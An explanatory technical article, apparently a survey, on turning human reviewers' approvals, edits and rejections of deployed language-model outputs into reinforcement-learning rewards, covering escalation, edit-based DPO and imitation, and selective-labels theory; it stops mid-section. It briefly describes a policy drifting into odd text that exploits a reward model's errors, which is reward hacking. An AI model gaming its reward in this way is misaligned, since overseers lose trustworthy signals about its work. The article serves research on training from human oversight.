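# Turning human approvals, rejections and edits into training rewards for deployed language models

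## What the reviewer does and what the training needs

Many companies that use a language model to answer customers or operate software have a person check some of its outputs before they take effect. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects each of these outputs. The first purpose of this verdict is to keep bad outputs from reaching a customer or a database, but it also records what a competent person thought of the model's work on a real case, which makes it attractive as training material. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward. Developers could use it here by converting each verdict into a number and training the model to produce outputs that earn higher numbers.

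Reviewers try to catch mistakes in a small, suspicious-looking part of the traffic, but training works best with large numbers of fresh judgements on whatever the model writes. Most of the technical problems in turning reviews into rewards come from this mismatch.

### How an output reaches a reviewer

Escalation means sending an output to a person for a verdict before it takes effect. A fixed rule often decides which outputs to escalate. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes software that works this way. LangChain makes tools for building agents, which are language models that act through other programs. A company using those tools lists the actions that must wait for a person. In one of LangChain's examples, the agent must wait for review before writing a file or running a database command, but not before reading data. The company can also attach a condition, so that a database command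 pauses only when it would do something other than read. Commands that the condition lets through run immediately, and no reviewer sees them.

The model can also escalate to a person itself. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained a support agent at T-Tech that handles each customer message in one of four ways, including an answer, a clarifying question and a handoff to a human operator. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the ability to halt after a failure and return control to the user among an agent's core characteristics. Such stops seem to be common. According to Digital Watch, in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Anthropic studied millions of interactions and found that its coding agent, Claude Code, paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted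 it. But a clarifying question is weaker than a request for a verdict, and a plain handoff leaves only the decision to hand off, with no draft to judge, because the operator writes the reply.

Systems usually escalate unusual cases to a reviewer. *ShopEase* (2026), which describes a support system made of several cooperating agents, lists complexity, uncertainty and customer-specific requirements as reasons to escalate. Maginative's *How to Build AI Agents* highlights two triggers from OpenAI's guide, high-risk actions and repeated failure. These criteria make sensible use of a reviewer's time, but they also make it very likely that the outputs with verdicts differ from those without.

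### Three verdicts

A reviewer in LangChain's system can let an action run as proposed, change it before it runs, or cancel it. A fourth option lets the reviewer answer a question from the model, without judging an action. After an edit, the software notifies the model that a reviewer replaced its action. The model's original action stays in the conversation, so both versions are available, and learning from the edit requires both.

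The verdicts differ in how much information they carry. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback on generated text, define feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a judgement, which can be a score, a ranking, a corrected version or free text. Approval and rejection are a score with only two values, good and bad. Fernandes and colleagues warn that scores may not distinguish well between outputs of similar quality, and an approval looks the same whether the reviewer admired the reply or thought it just good enough to send. An edit shows where the reply went wrong and what the reviewer wanted instead. A written reason for a rejection could be even more useful, but LangChain makes it optional. The reviewer can't give a ranking because they see only one draft.

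Suppose a model at a support desk writes 10,000 replies a day of about 400 tokens each. A token is the unit of text that a model produces at each step, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. A rule escalates 300 of the replies to reviewers, and the other 9,700 go straight to customers. The reviewers approve 210, edit 60 and reject 30. Some verdicts come within the hour, and others come after three days. Such delays are unsurprising, since LangChain built its software to hold a paused action for minutes, hours or even days until somebody responds.

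### Oversight verdicts and paid annotation

Developers who want human judgements for training normally buy them. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor is about $500,000 and that buyers discard much of the first batches while they settle the method. Buyer and vendor agree on detailed written instructions. The annotators mostly compare two outputs and mark the better one, and their mistakes do not immediately harm customers.

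Oversight has a different purpose, which the European Union's AI Act sets out for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* (2026), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. Producing good training labels is not part of that purpose. A reviewer who does this job well stops harmful replies, but she has no duty to be consistent with her colleagues, explain her decisions, or mark down a reply that is harmless but dull.

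The reviewer may not read closely what she approves. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The comparison is imperfect because most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a plan gives a person more to disagree with. Still, a training procedure that counted each of those prompt approvals as a considered judgement would be training the model partly on reflexive clicks.

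Reviewers also know things that the model does not. Stoianov and colleagues split 2,760 old operator replies into 8,680 factual claims and could verify only 74.8% of them from the knowledge base and records available to their model. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. The operators may have been right, but a model that learns to copy them learns to state facts it cannot check. An edit carries the same risk when the reviewer adds a delivery date from a screen that the model cannot read.

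A rejection without an explanation does not identify the cause of a failure, which may have little to do with the model. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model for a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. According to the paper, a failure there can originate in a tool, the written procedure or the surrounding software, and no verifier exists to certify a whole conversation as correct. The system sorts failures by cause before any training.

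Even edits may need checking before they are used for training. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), the developers logged every edit that support staff made to the model's notes as a before-and-after pair. A language model and human reviewers then compared the two versions, and the developers trained only on pairs with a clear improvement.

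A company can ask reviewers for both at once. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 40 Airbnb support agents annotate the model's suggestions while they served customers. Each agent annotated about 11 cases a day, for more than 5,000 in all. The agents marked which of two suggested replies they preferred, whether they adopted it and why, and whether the model had drawn on relevant knowledge. Checkers then looked for conflicts between these annotations and what the agents had sent. The agreement score was 0.832 for preferences and 0.923 for the relevance of the knowledge, compared with 0.635 and 0.436 for labels that annotators produced offline. Some of this gain may come from the method itself, since agents who label a suggestion while writing to the customer have their own reply in front of them. The method also took work that ordinary oversight does not require, such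 as providing a second suggestion for agents to compare.

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the newsletter Interconnects, in *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, proposed a rough rule that higher-quality human signals are scarcer. Paid judgements are better but scarcer than the signals people leave in ordinary use. Oversight verdicts arguably combine the weaknesses of both, since they are scarce, like paid judgements, and as uneven in quality as signals from ordinary use.

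### What the training needs

In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in a given context. The context is the conversation so far and any records the model has retrieved. The model generates its output one token at a time, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it. Training gives each output a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to increase the average reward.

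The method that raises it is usually some version of the policy gradient, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook on the subject, writes in a form close to this:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t\Bigr]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ is the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $p_t$ is the probability that the policy, $\pi_\theta$, gives the token at position $t$ after the context $x$ and the earlier tokens. For each token in an output, the formula takes the small change to the parameters that would make that token more probable in that place and multiplies it by the advantage, $A_t$. It then adds up the results over the tokens and averages over many outputs. A positive advantage makes the token more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely.

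The advantage measures how much better an output or token did than was normal in that context. As a crude example, suppose the support desk gives an approved reply a reward of 1 and any other reviewed reply 0. The average over the 300 is 0.7, so an approval has an advantage of 0.3 and a rejection has an advantage of −0.7. Without subtracting the average, a rejection would multiply every change by zero, and the model would learn nothing from it directly. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. Some current algorithms, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), get a more precise baseline by generating several outputs from the policy for the same prompt and comparing their rewards. Live verdicts are not enough on their own for this comparison, because each customer message gets one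 reply and at most one verdict.

Standard training from human feedback uses a second model to make up for the shortage of human judgements. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from annotators and use them to train a reward model, which predicts the reward for outputs that nobody has reviewed. Finally, over many rounds, the language model, now called the policy, generates outputs for a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and developers use the policy gradient to update the policy. People judge a limited set of examples once, and the reward model can then score as many new outputs as training requires.

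A reward model imitates people's judgements imperfectly, so a policy under strong pressure to raise its score can drift into odd text that happens to score well. To guard against this, developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the copy. This is called the "KL penalty" because the distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common in training for reasoning tasks with checkable answers, where many developers turn it off entirely. But no program can confirm that a reviewer was right to approve a reply, so most of the argument for a penalty still applies to training on reviewers' verdicts.

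Finally, the policy gradient needs on-policy data, meaning outputs from the same version of the model that the training is updating. The formula averages over what the current policy would write, and an old batch of outputs came from a different policy. Jiang and colleagues add the practical reason that some failures appear only after a model is deployed, in situations its own behaviour created, so conversations from the system it replaced do not contain them. Verdicts meet the on-policy requirement at first, since the reviewer judges the deployed model's own draft. An edited reply meets it less clearly, because a person wrote part of it and the model might never have produced those words.

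### The four difficulties

The support desk gets only 300 verdicts a day, covering 3% of the replies. Some arrive late, and in three days the model writes another 30,000 replies and the company may well have updated it. Reviewers judge only the replies that the rule escalated, so nobody knows how many of the other 9,700 they would have rejected. Each verdict also covers about 400 token choices, even when the reviewer rejected the reply for a single wrong date.

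## Theory: how a verdict becomes a reward

The support desk's crude reward is 1 for an approved reply and 0 for any other reviewed reply. This makes approved wording more likely, but it doesn't train the model to hold back a doubtful draft, and it treats a reply with one wrong date the same as a reply the reviewer threw away. Developers can fix the first problem by choosing different reward values, but fixing the second requires using the text of the edit.

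### A threshold for approval and rejection

Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts by pressing a key. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the developers wanted the model to show nothing when acceptance was unlikely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain their approach with a cut-off of 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

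$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds 25%. A suggestion with a 30% chance gains 0.05 on average over showing nothing, and one with a 20% chance loses 0.05.

For any other threshold $\tau$, the rewards are $1-\tau$ for acceptance and $-\tau$ for rejection, and the expected reward is $p-\tau$. More generally, if acceptance earns $a$ and rejection costs $b$, showing the output pays when

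$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

A company can therefore derive the threshold from its own gains and losses. If an approved draft saves an operator four minutes and a rejected one wastes one minute, the model should offer a draft whenever its chance of approval is above 20%. The crude reward has $b=0$, so the threshold is zero and any draft with some chance of approval is worth offering.

The threshold works only because the model can earn 0 by doing nothing. A model that must answer every message has an expected reward of $(a+b)p-b$, which is highest for the draft with the highest $p$ whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. The support desk could use a threshold only if its model is allowed to pass a message to an operator without drafting a reply.

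Jackson and colleagues also considered training a separate model to predict acceptance and hiding suggestions that scored too low. They cite a finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, did this in 2022 using a simple statistical model with 11 features and a cut-off of 15%. The threshold reward instead changes the model that writes the suggestions, and nobody has to estimate $p$ explicitly. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. After training on it, the model made fewer suggestions and users accepted a larger share of them.

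Here $p$ is the chance of approval, which can differ a lot from the chance that the output is right. If reviewers approve nearly everything without thinking, as many Claude Code users seem to do with permission prompts, $p$ is above the threshold for almost every output.

### Three uses of an edit

An edited reply fits neither of the two rewards, since the reviewer neither accepted it as it stood nor discarded it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set up the problem in the form later work has used. In each round the model receives a context $x$ and writes a draft $y$, and the user changes the draft to $y'$. The edit cost of the round is $c=\Delta(y,y')$, which Gao and colleagues measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.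 The aim is to minimize the total cost over all rounds.

Gao and colleagues had a frozen model infer each user's preferences from past edits, then put a description of those preferences into later prompts. They thought fine-tuning a model for every user would be expensive and might undo its safety testing. They noted, however, that developers could use the edited text as a training target or pair it with the draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) added the edit cost as a third option and analysed all three.

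The simplest option is imitation. Developers train the policy to make the edited texts as probable as possible. With $\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}$ for the average over the logged edits, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\bigl[\log \pi(y'\mid x)\bigr]$$

This treats $y'$ as a good answer, which it may not be. A busy reviewer might correct a wrong price and leave three clumsy sentences unchanged, and the model would then learn the clumsy sentences along with the corrected price.

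A preference method assumes only that the edited text is better than the draft. Misra and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. It compares the policy with the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, through the score

$$s_\pi(x,y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

which is positive when a text is more probable under the policy than under the reference model. The objective is

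$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,s_\pi(x,y') - s_\pi(x,y)\,]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method ties the policy to the reference model. Training raises the probability of the edited text relative to the draft, with both measured against the reference model.

The third option uses only the size of the edit. Developers first fit a cost model $\hat f$ that predicts the edit cost of any draft, by minimising its squared error on the log. They then use reinforcement learning to find a policy whose drafts have a low predicted cost:

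$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[\hat f(x,y) + \beta\, s_\pi(x,y)\bigr]$$

The cost model is a reward model with the sign reversed, and the second term is the KL penalty. Of the three options, only this one lets the policy learn from drafts that no reviewer has seen.

### What approvals and rejections add

An approval is an edit that changes nothing, so $y'=y$. Misra and colleagues call this an empty edit, and its edit cost is 0. For imitation, it supplies the model's own draft as the text to copy. If the draft is fresh, copying it has the same effect as a policy gradient step with a reward of 1 for approval and no baseline. But an approval contributes nothing to DPO. Because the two texts are identical, the two terms inside $\sigma$ cancel for every policy, and no change to the parameters can reduce the loss.

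A bare rejection is worse for all three methods, because it supplies no $y'$ to imitate, to pair with the draft, or to measure a distance to. A developer could assign every rejection some large distance, but would have to choose the number. On a typical day, the support desk's 300 verdicts supply 270 texts to imitate, of which 210 are the model's own words, and only 60 useful pairs. The 30 rejected drafts, presumably the worst of the day, go unused.

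Other methods can use them. Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a training objective for single outputs that somebody has marked as desirable or undesirable. *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training, gives a loss for each output, which training tries to reduce. It amounts to $\ell_D$ for a desirable output and $\ell_U$ for an undesirable one:

$$\ell_D = \lambda_D\,\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[z_0 - s_\pi(x,y)]\bigr), \qquad \ell_U = \lambda_U\,\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[s_\pi(x,y) - z_0]\bigr)$$

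$s_\pi$ is the same score as in DPO, and $z_0$ is a reference point that estimates how far the policy has moved overall. The loss falls when a desirable output's score rises above the reference point or an undesirable output's score drops below it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let developers correct for an imbalance, such as the desk's seven approvals for every rejection. According to *SLIME*, KTO has matched or beaten DPO even without pairs, but it cannot determine what the reviewer would have preferred to the rejected draft.

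### Where edit distance misleads

Suppose the model writes "Your deposit is not refundable" when the deposit is refundable, and the reviewer deletes "not", a one-token edit. Another reviewer receives an accurate 400-token reply and changes 300 tokens because they prefer bullet points. The second edit distance is 300 times the first, even though the second edit was a matter of taste and the first corrected an error that would have cost a customer money.

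This distorts training that minimizes the average cost. If each kind of edit happens in one reply out of 20, correcting the false "not" adds 0.05 tokens to the average cost of a reply, and restyling adds 15. Eliminating every false "not" would therefore reduce the average cost only as much as making the restyling edits a third of a percent shorter.

Large restylings are easy to find in the research. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the simulated user turns a factual summary of a diamond robbery into a story for young children that begins "Once upon a time", replacing almost the whole text. Gao and colleagues also report a normalised distance, which divides the distance by the length of the longer text so that one long reply cannot dominate the total. Normalising doesn't help with the false "not", which scores about 0.0025 in a 400-token reply, while the restyling scores about 0.75.

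Common tools for comparing meanings instead of tokens have a similar weakness. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, found that evaluation metrics learned from language models were insensitive to negation. They reduced the problem by training a metric on a dataset of negated sentences. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes the problem in text embeddings, the lists of numbers that many systems use to compare meanings. The usual notion of similarity between embeddings mainly reflects a text's topic and leaves out negation. A developer who replaced edit distance with one of these measures would need to test it on edits that add or remove a negation.

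Edit distance is not even a very reliable measure of the reviewer's effort. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) compared several measures with the time people took to edit. When editors could copy from expert text, a measure based on data compression tracked editing time best, with a correlation of 0.81. This is because pasting in a paragraph takes seconds, but edit distance counts it as dozens of inserted tokens. Even a perfect measure of effort, though, would give the deleted "not" almost no weight, because deleting it takes almost no effort.

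DPO, the preference method, avoids part of this problem because it counts each pair once, however small the change. The corrected "not" therefore counts as much as the restyling. Imitation dilutes the correction, since most of the 400 tokens in the corrected reply are words the model had already written. Neither method by itself identifies which words were at fault, which is a problem of credit assignment.

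### When a correction is only a partial improvement

Theorists studied partial corrections before language models were writing drafts for people. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, analysed systems whose users respond to a result with a slightly better one, which need not be the best. They measured the quality of a correction by a fraction $\alpha$:

$$R(x,y') - R(x,y) \;=\; \alpha\,\bigl[R(x,y^*) - R(x,y)\bigr] - \xi$$

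Here $R$ is the user's measure of quality, which the system never observes, and $y^*$ is the best possible answer. If $\xi$ is zero, the correction closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the draft and the best answer. A positive $\xi$ allows for corrections that close less of the gap or widen it. Shivaswamy and Joachims also used the web searches of 16 students to check whether real behaviour supplies useful corrections. Moving a student's clicked results to the top improved the ranking about 60% of the time and worsened it about 10% of the time.

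*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to language models and edited drafts. It proved that the average shortfall in quality is at most the sum of the average $\xi$ and the preference learner's average error, divided by $\alpha$. Halving $\alpha$, the quality of the corrections, therefore doubles the bound. Because $R$ is the user's own judgement, deleting a false "not" can count as a large improvement.

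Tucker and colleagues tested the approach with simulated corrections from an "expert" model. On a summarisation task, the policy improved even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of each draft. It also kept learning from noisier corrections, more than 35% of which were worse than the drafts they replaced by the end of training. When the corrections were only slightly better than the drafts, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time, versus 56% after training on ordinary comparisons between two of the model's own drafts. These corrections were whole new texts that the researchers selected using the expert's reward, so they may carry more information than a hurried reviewer's edit.

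### How Misra and colleagues compare the three uses

Misra and colleagues contribute a comparison of imitation, preference learning and reinforcement learning on the same log. They write that they know of no earlier theory of learning from edits, though the bound from Tucker and colleagues covers edited drafts.

They assume that the log consists of drafts from the reference model and that future contexts come from the same distribution as the logged ones. The best policy, $\pi^*$, is the one with the lowest expected edit cost after adding the KL penalty. It has the form

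$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the edit cost that a draft incurs on average. Their main assumption about people, which they call the balance equation, connects the user's habits to this policy:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

Here $q(y'\mid x,y)$ is the probability that a user who receives $y$ edits it into $y'$. If $y'$ is ten times as probable as $y$ under the best policy, the user is ten times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to change $y'$ into $y$. Another assumption is that, whatever the draft, the user has a probability of at least $\gamma_{\min}$ of producing the best reply in one edit.

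The balance equation is convenient because it makes the logged pairs fit the statistical model behind DPO. Under it, the probability that $y'$ is the edited version and $y$ the draft, and not the other way round, is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

But this assumption is hard to reconcile with the deleted "not". Suppose the reference model finds both versions of each reply equally likely, and reviewers make the 300-token restyling 1,000 times as often as they reverse it. By the equation, $\beta$ must then be about 43. With that value, reviewers would delete a false "not", a one-token edit, only about 1.02 times as often as they would insert one into a correct reply. Competent reviewers would make the correction far more often than the error. Misra and colleagues give an example in which the assumption holds, but the edit distance in that example treats every change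 as equally large.

Given these assumptions, they derived how much data each method needs to come within a chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the best policy.

For imitation, the crucial quantity is how far a single edit moves a draft towards the best reply. Misra and colleagues prove that one round of editing shrinks the distance between the distribution of drafts and the best policy to at most $1-\gamma_{\min}$ times its previous size. Imitation learns to write as the reference model would after one round of editing, so even with unlimited data the guarantee leaves an error proportional to

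$$(1-\gamma_{\min})\,D(\pi_{\text{ref}},\pi^*)$$

where $D$ is the average distance between the two policies. If reviewers reach the best reply at least 90% of the time, a tenth of the original distance can remain. If they reach it 10% of the time, nine tenths can.

The guarantee for DPO has no such leftover error, and $\gamma_{\min}$ does not appear in it. The number of edits it requires grows as

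$$\frac{C_{\text{pref}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta^2\,\sigma'(-V_{\max})^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

In this expression, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The important term is $C_{\text{pref}}$, which is small when the logged pairs cover the kinds of replies the candidate policies would produce. $V_{\max}$ limits how far those policies can move from the reference model. The derivative $\sigma'$ shrinks roughly exponentially as $V_{\max}$ grows, so allowing large departures can make the requirement very large. The guarantee also depends on the balance equation.

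Reinforcement learning on the edit cost does not need the balance equation. It requires a number of edits that grows as

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta) + \bar C_*^{\,2}\, d\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate cost models and $d$ measures how complex they are. $\bar C_*$ is large when the best policy often writes replies that the reference model rarely wrote, because the log then contains little evidence about their cost. To prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the cost model, the analysis uses the highest cost that any cost model consistent with the log would predict. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that computing this is impractical in general.

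No method is always best, because these quantities vary independently. Imitation works best when reviewers usually correct the drafts fully, or when the drafts were nearly right. DPO needs the least data when the logged pairs cover the relevant replies well. Reinforcement learning works best when neither condition holds, provided that the reference model sometimes writes good replies and the cost follows a simple pattern. A company could not easily check these conditions from its log, because they are defined in terms of the best policy, which nobody has.

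Misra and colleagues therefore also propose two combinations. Early ensembling trains one policy on the DPO and imitation objectives together. Late ensembling trains several policies separately and chooses among them in live use, favouring the one with the lowest average edit cost so far while still trying those it has used less.

### A test with simulated editors

The tasks for the experiment came from Gao and colleagues, who had a model summarise documents and write emails from notes. Each source of documents has a hidden list of preferences. For Wikipedia pages, for example, the user wants brief bullet points with parallel structure. GPT-4 acted as the user and first checked whether a draft met the preferences, editing it only if it did not. Gao and colleagues added this check because GPT-4 otherwise edited every draft, including good ones. Over 200 rounds, their method of inferring preferences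 with a frozen model reduced the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails.

Misra and colleagues trained the model's parameters instead. Their agent was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model, and the larger Qwen3 32B played the user. They logged 20,000 examples for summarisation and 10,000 for email. They collected each log twice, once with a strong editor that applied every preference on the list and once with a weak editor that applied a random selection. The test had 200 rounds, always with the strong editor, and they repeated it with three random seeds.

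They did not run reinforcement learning, the only one of the three methods that uses the edit cost as a reward, saying it was difficult to implement. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about that method.

The table gives the average edit cost per reply, as a fraction of the draft's length. Lower is better, and a value can exceed 1 when the user's version is longer than the draft. The last column, taken from Misra and colleagues, gives each method's largest gap from the best method in any of the four settings.

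| Method | Summaries, strong editor in log | Summaries, weak editor in log | Emails, strong editor in log | Emails, weak editor in log | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

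The results for imitation fit the theory. On summaries, imitation nearly halved the edit cost after training on a strong editor's log, but barely helped after training on a weak editor's. DPO did better than imitation on emails with either log, but on summaries with the strong editor's log it did worse than no training, which the theory does not obviously predict. Misra and colleagues noticed that models trained with DPO or the early ensemble tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and trimmed the repetitions from all methods' outputs before scoring. This instability may partly explain DPO's poor result on summaries.

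Combining DPO with imitation gave by far the best summaries, perhaps because the imitation term kept the model close to normal text. But with the weak editor's log, the same combination hardly improved emails. The early and late ensembles are nearly tied on the largest gap, at 0.161 and 0.159, and the late ensemble has to run inferior policies for some rounds to determine which is best. The main pattern held when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user in the test.

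The hidden preferences concern style, tone and format, so a good edit usually changes many words, and edit distance is a reasonable measure. The simulated editors had no refund policy to check, so they would probably have made no edits to a draft that had the right tone but contained a "not" that made it false.

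## Theory: learning when only escalated outputs are reviewed

Imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning on edit costs all learn from a log of verdicts, and the support desk's log holds only the 300 replies that its rule escalated. Reviewers edited or rejected 90 of them, or 30%. Nobody knows the figure for the other 9,700. If it is 2%, or 194 replies, the desk's model writes 284 faulty replies out of 10,000 (2.84%), and more than two thirds of them reach customers unnoticed.

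### Selective labels

Data like this has selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determined which cases have a known answer. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. The defendants with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, express the difficulty in terms of probabilities. Let $X$ be the information a model has about a case, $Y$ the true label, and $D=1$ the decision that reveals that label. A developer wants $P(Y\mid X)$, but training on the revealed cases estimates $P(Y\mid X, D=1)$. At the support desk, $D=1$ means the rule escalated the reply.

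The two probabilities are equal if escalation depends only on $X$ and every kind of reply has some chance of escalation. The desk could easily fail to meet both conditions. Its rule may depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as a fraud flag on the account, and then the escalated replies are worse than unescalated ones with the same input. Or the rule may escalate every refund and no delivery question, so the reward model's scores for deliveries are extrapolated from verdicts on refunds. Standard statistical corrections assume positivity, which means that every case has some chance of a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption rarely holds under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so no data exist on what they would have done if released.

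A reward model can overestimate or underestimate the faults in unescalated replies. If it carried over the 30%, it would predict 2,910 faulty replies among the 9,700 instead of 194. Underestimating is more dangerous. If the language model starts giving customers the address of a closed depot and no reviewer sees any delivery answers, the reward model may score those answers highly, and reinforcement learning would make them more common.

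Retraining on new verdicts doesn't necessarily help. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender that sees repayments only from the applicants it approves and retrains its model every period. Its first dataset contained no good borrowers from a group making up 15% of the population, and the model kept refusing everyone in that group. The lender could not have noticed the problem from its own figures. On the data it had collected, its model ranked a good borrower above a bad one with probability 0.811, where 0.5 is chance. A lender that started with representative data scored slightly lower on its own data, at 0.795. On an unbiased sample, the first lender's model scored 0.660 and the second's scored 0.756.

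At the desk, counting every unescalated reply as approved would label 194 faulty replies as good, more than twice as many as the reviewers caught. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, studied the same practice in medicine, where developers often record untested patients as healthy, even though doctors test some groups too rarely.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, proposed a model in which a learner gets feedback only on the items it accepts, just as someone finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. The support desk fits this model if escalating a reply counts as tasting it. The learner escalates a reply and receives the verdict when it predicts a fault; otherwise it sends the reply and gets no feedback. Both needless escalations and faulty replies that are sent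 count as mistakes.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main early result. Take a learner that, with feedback on everything, would make at most $M_+$ needless escalations and miss at most $M_-$ faults. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into a learner whose expected number of mistakes over $T$ replies, with one-sided feedback, is at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

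The second term comes from random checks. If the learner escalates a random share $p$ of the replies it would otherwise send, it causes up to $pT$ needless reviews. About $1/p$ faulty replies are sent for each one that a check catches, which adds $M_-/p$ mistakes. The sum is smallest when $p=\sqrt{M_-/T}$. With 10,000 replies and at most ten mistakes of each kind under full feedback, the learner should check about 3.2% of the replies it would otherwise send, and the bound rises from 20 mistakes to 642.

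Raman and colleagues proved that, with one-sided feedback, when one of the rules the learner is considering labels every item correctly, the number of mistakes can stay constant, grow like $\sqrt{T}$ or grow in proportion to $T$. With full feedback, only the first and last are possible. Suppose, for example, that exactly one kind of reply is faulty and the learner does not know which. Full feedback would reveal it after one mistake, but with one-sided feedback the expected number of mistakes grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

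In principle, the checks need not be random, since *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a learner that uses no randomness and has a slightly worse bound. The learner can make fewer mistakes if it picks which item to consider next, much as a company might pick replies from its log. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that the number of mistakes then grows at most logarithmically for some problems, but still grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ for others, including the single faulty kind.

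*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that some rule is always right, which is a poor match for reviewers who disagree. Its system can answer or abstain, and sees the correct answer only when it abstains. It is compared with the rule that abstains least often among those that never answer wrongly. The system keeps every candidate rule that it has not yet seen make an error. If the remaining rules agree, it follows them. If they disagree, it abstains with probability $p$ and otherwise answers. The extra reviews come to about $pT$ at most, and the bound on mistakes is proportional to $1/p$, so doubling $p$ halves that bound. Gangrade and colleagues also proved that no method can achieve a trade-off that scales better with $T$.

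The constants in the bound are too large for it to help a company decide how much to check. With ten candidate rules, a checking rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the bound allows about 54,000 mistakes, which is more than five days of the desk's traffic.

### What a random audit buys

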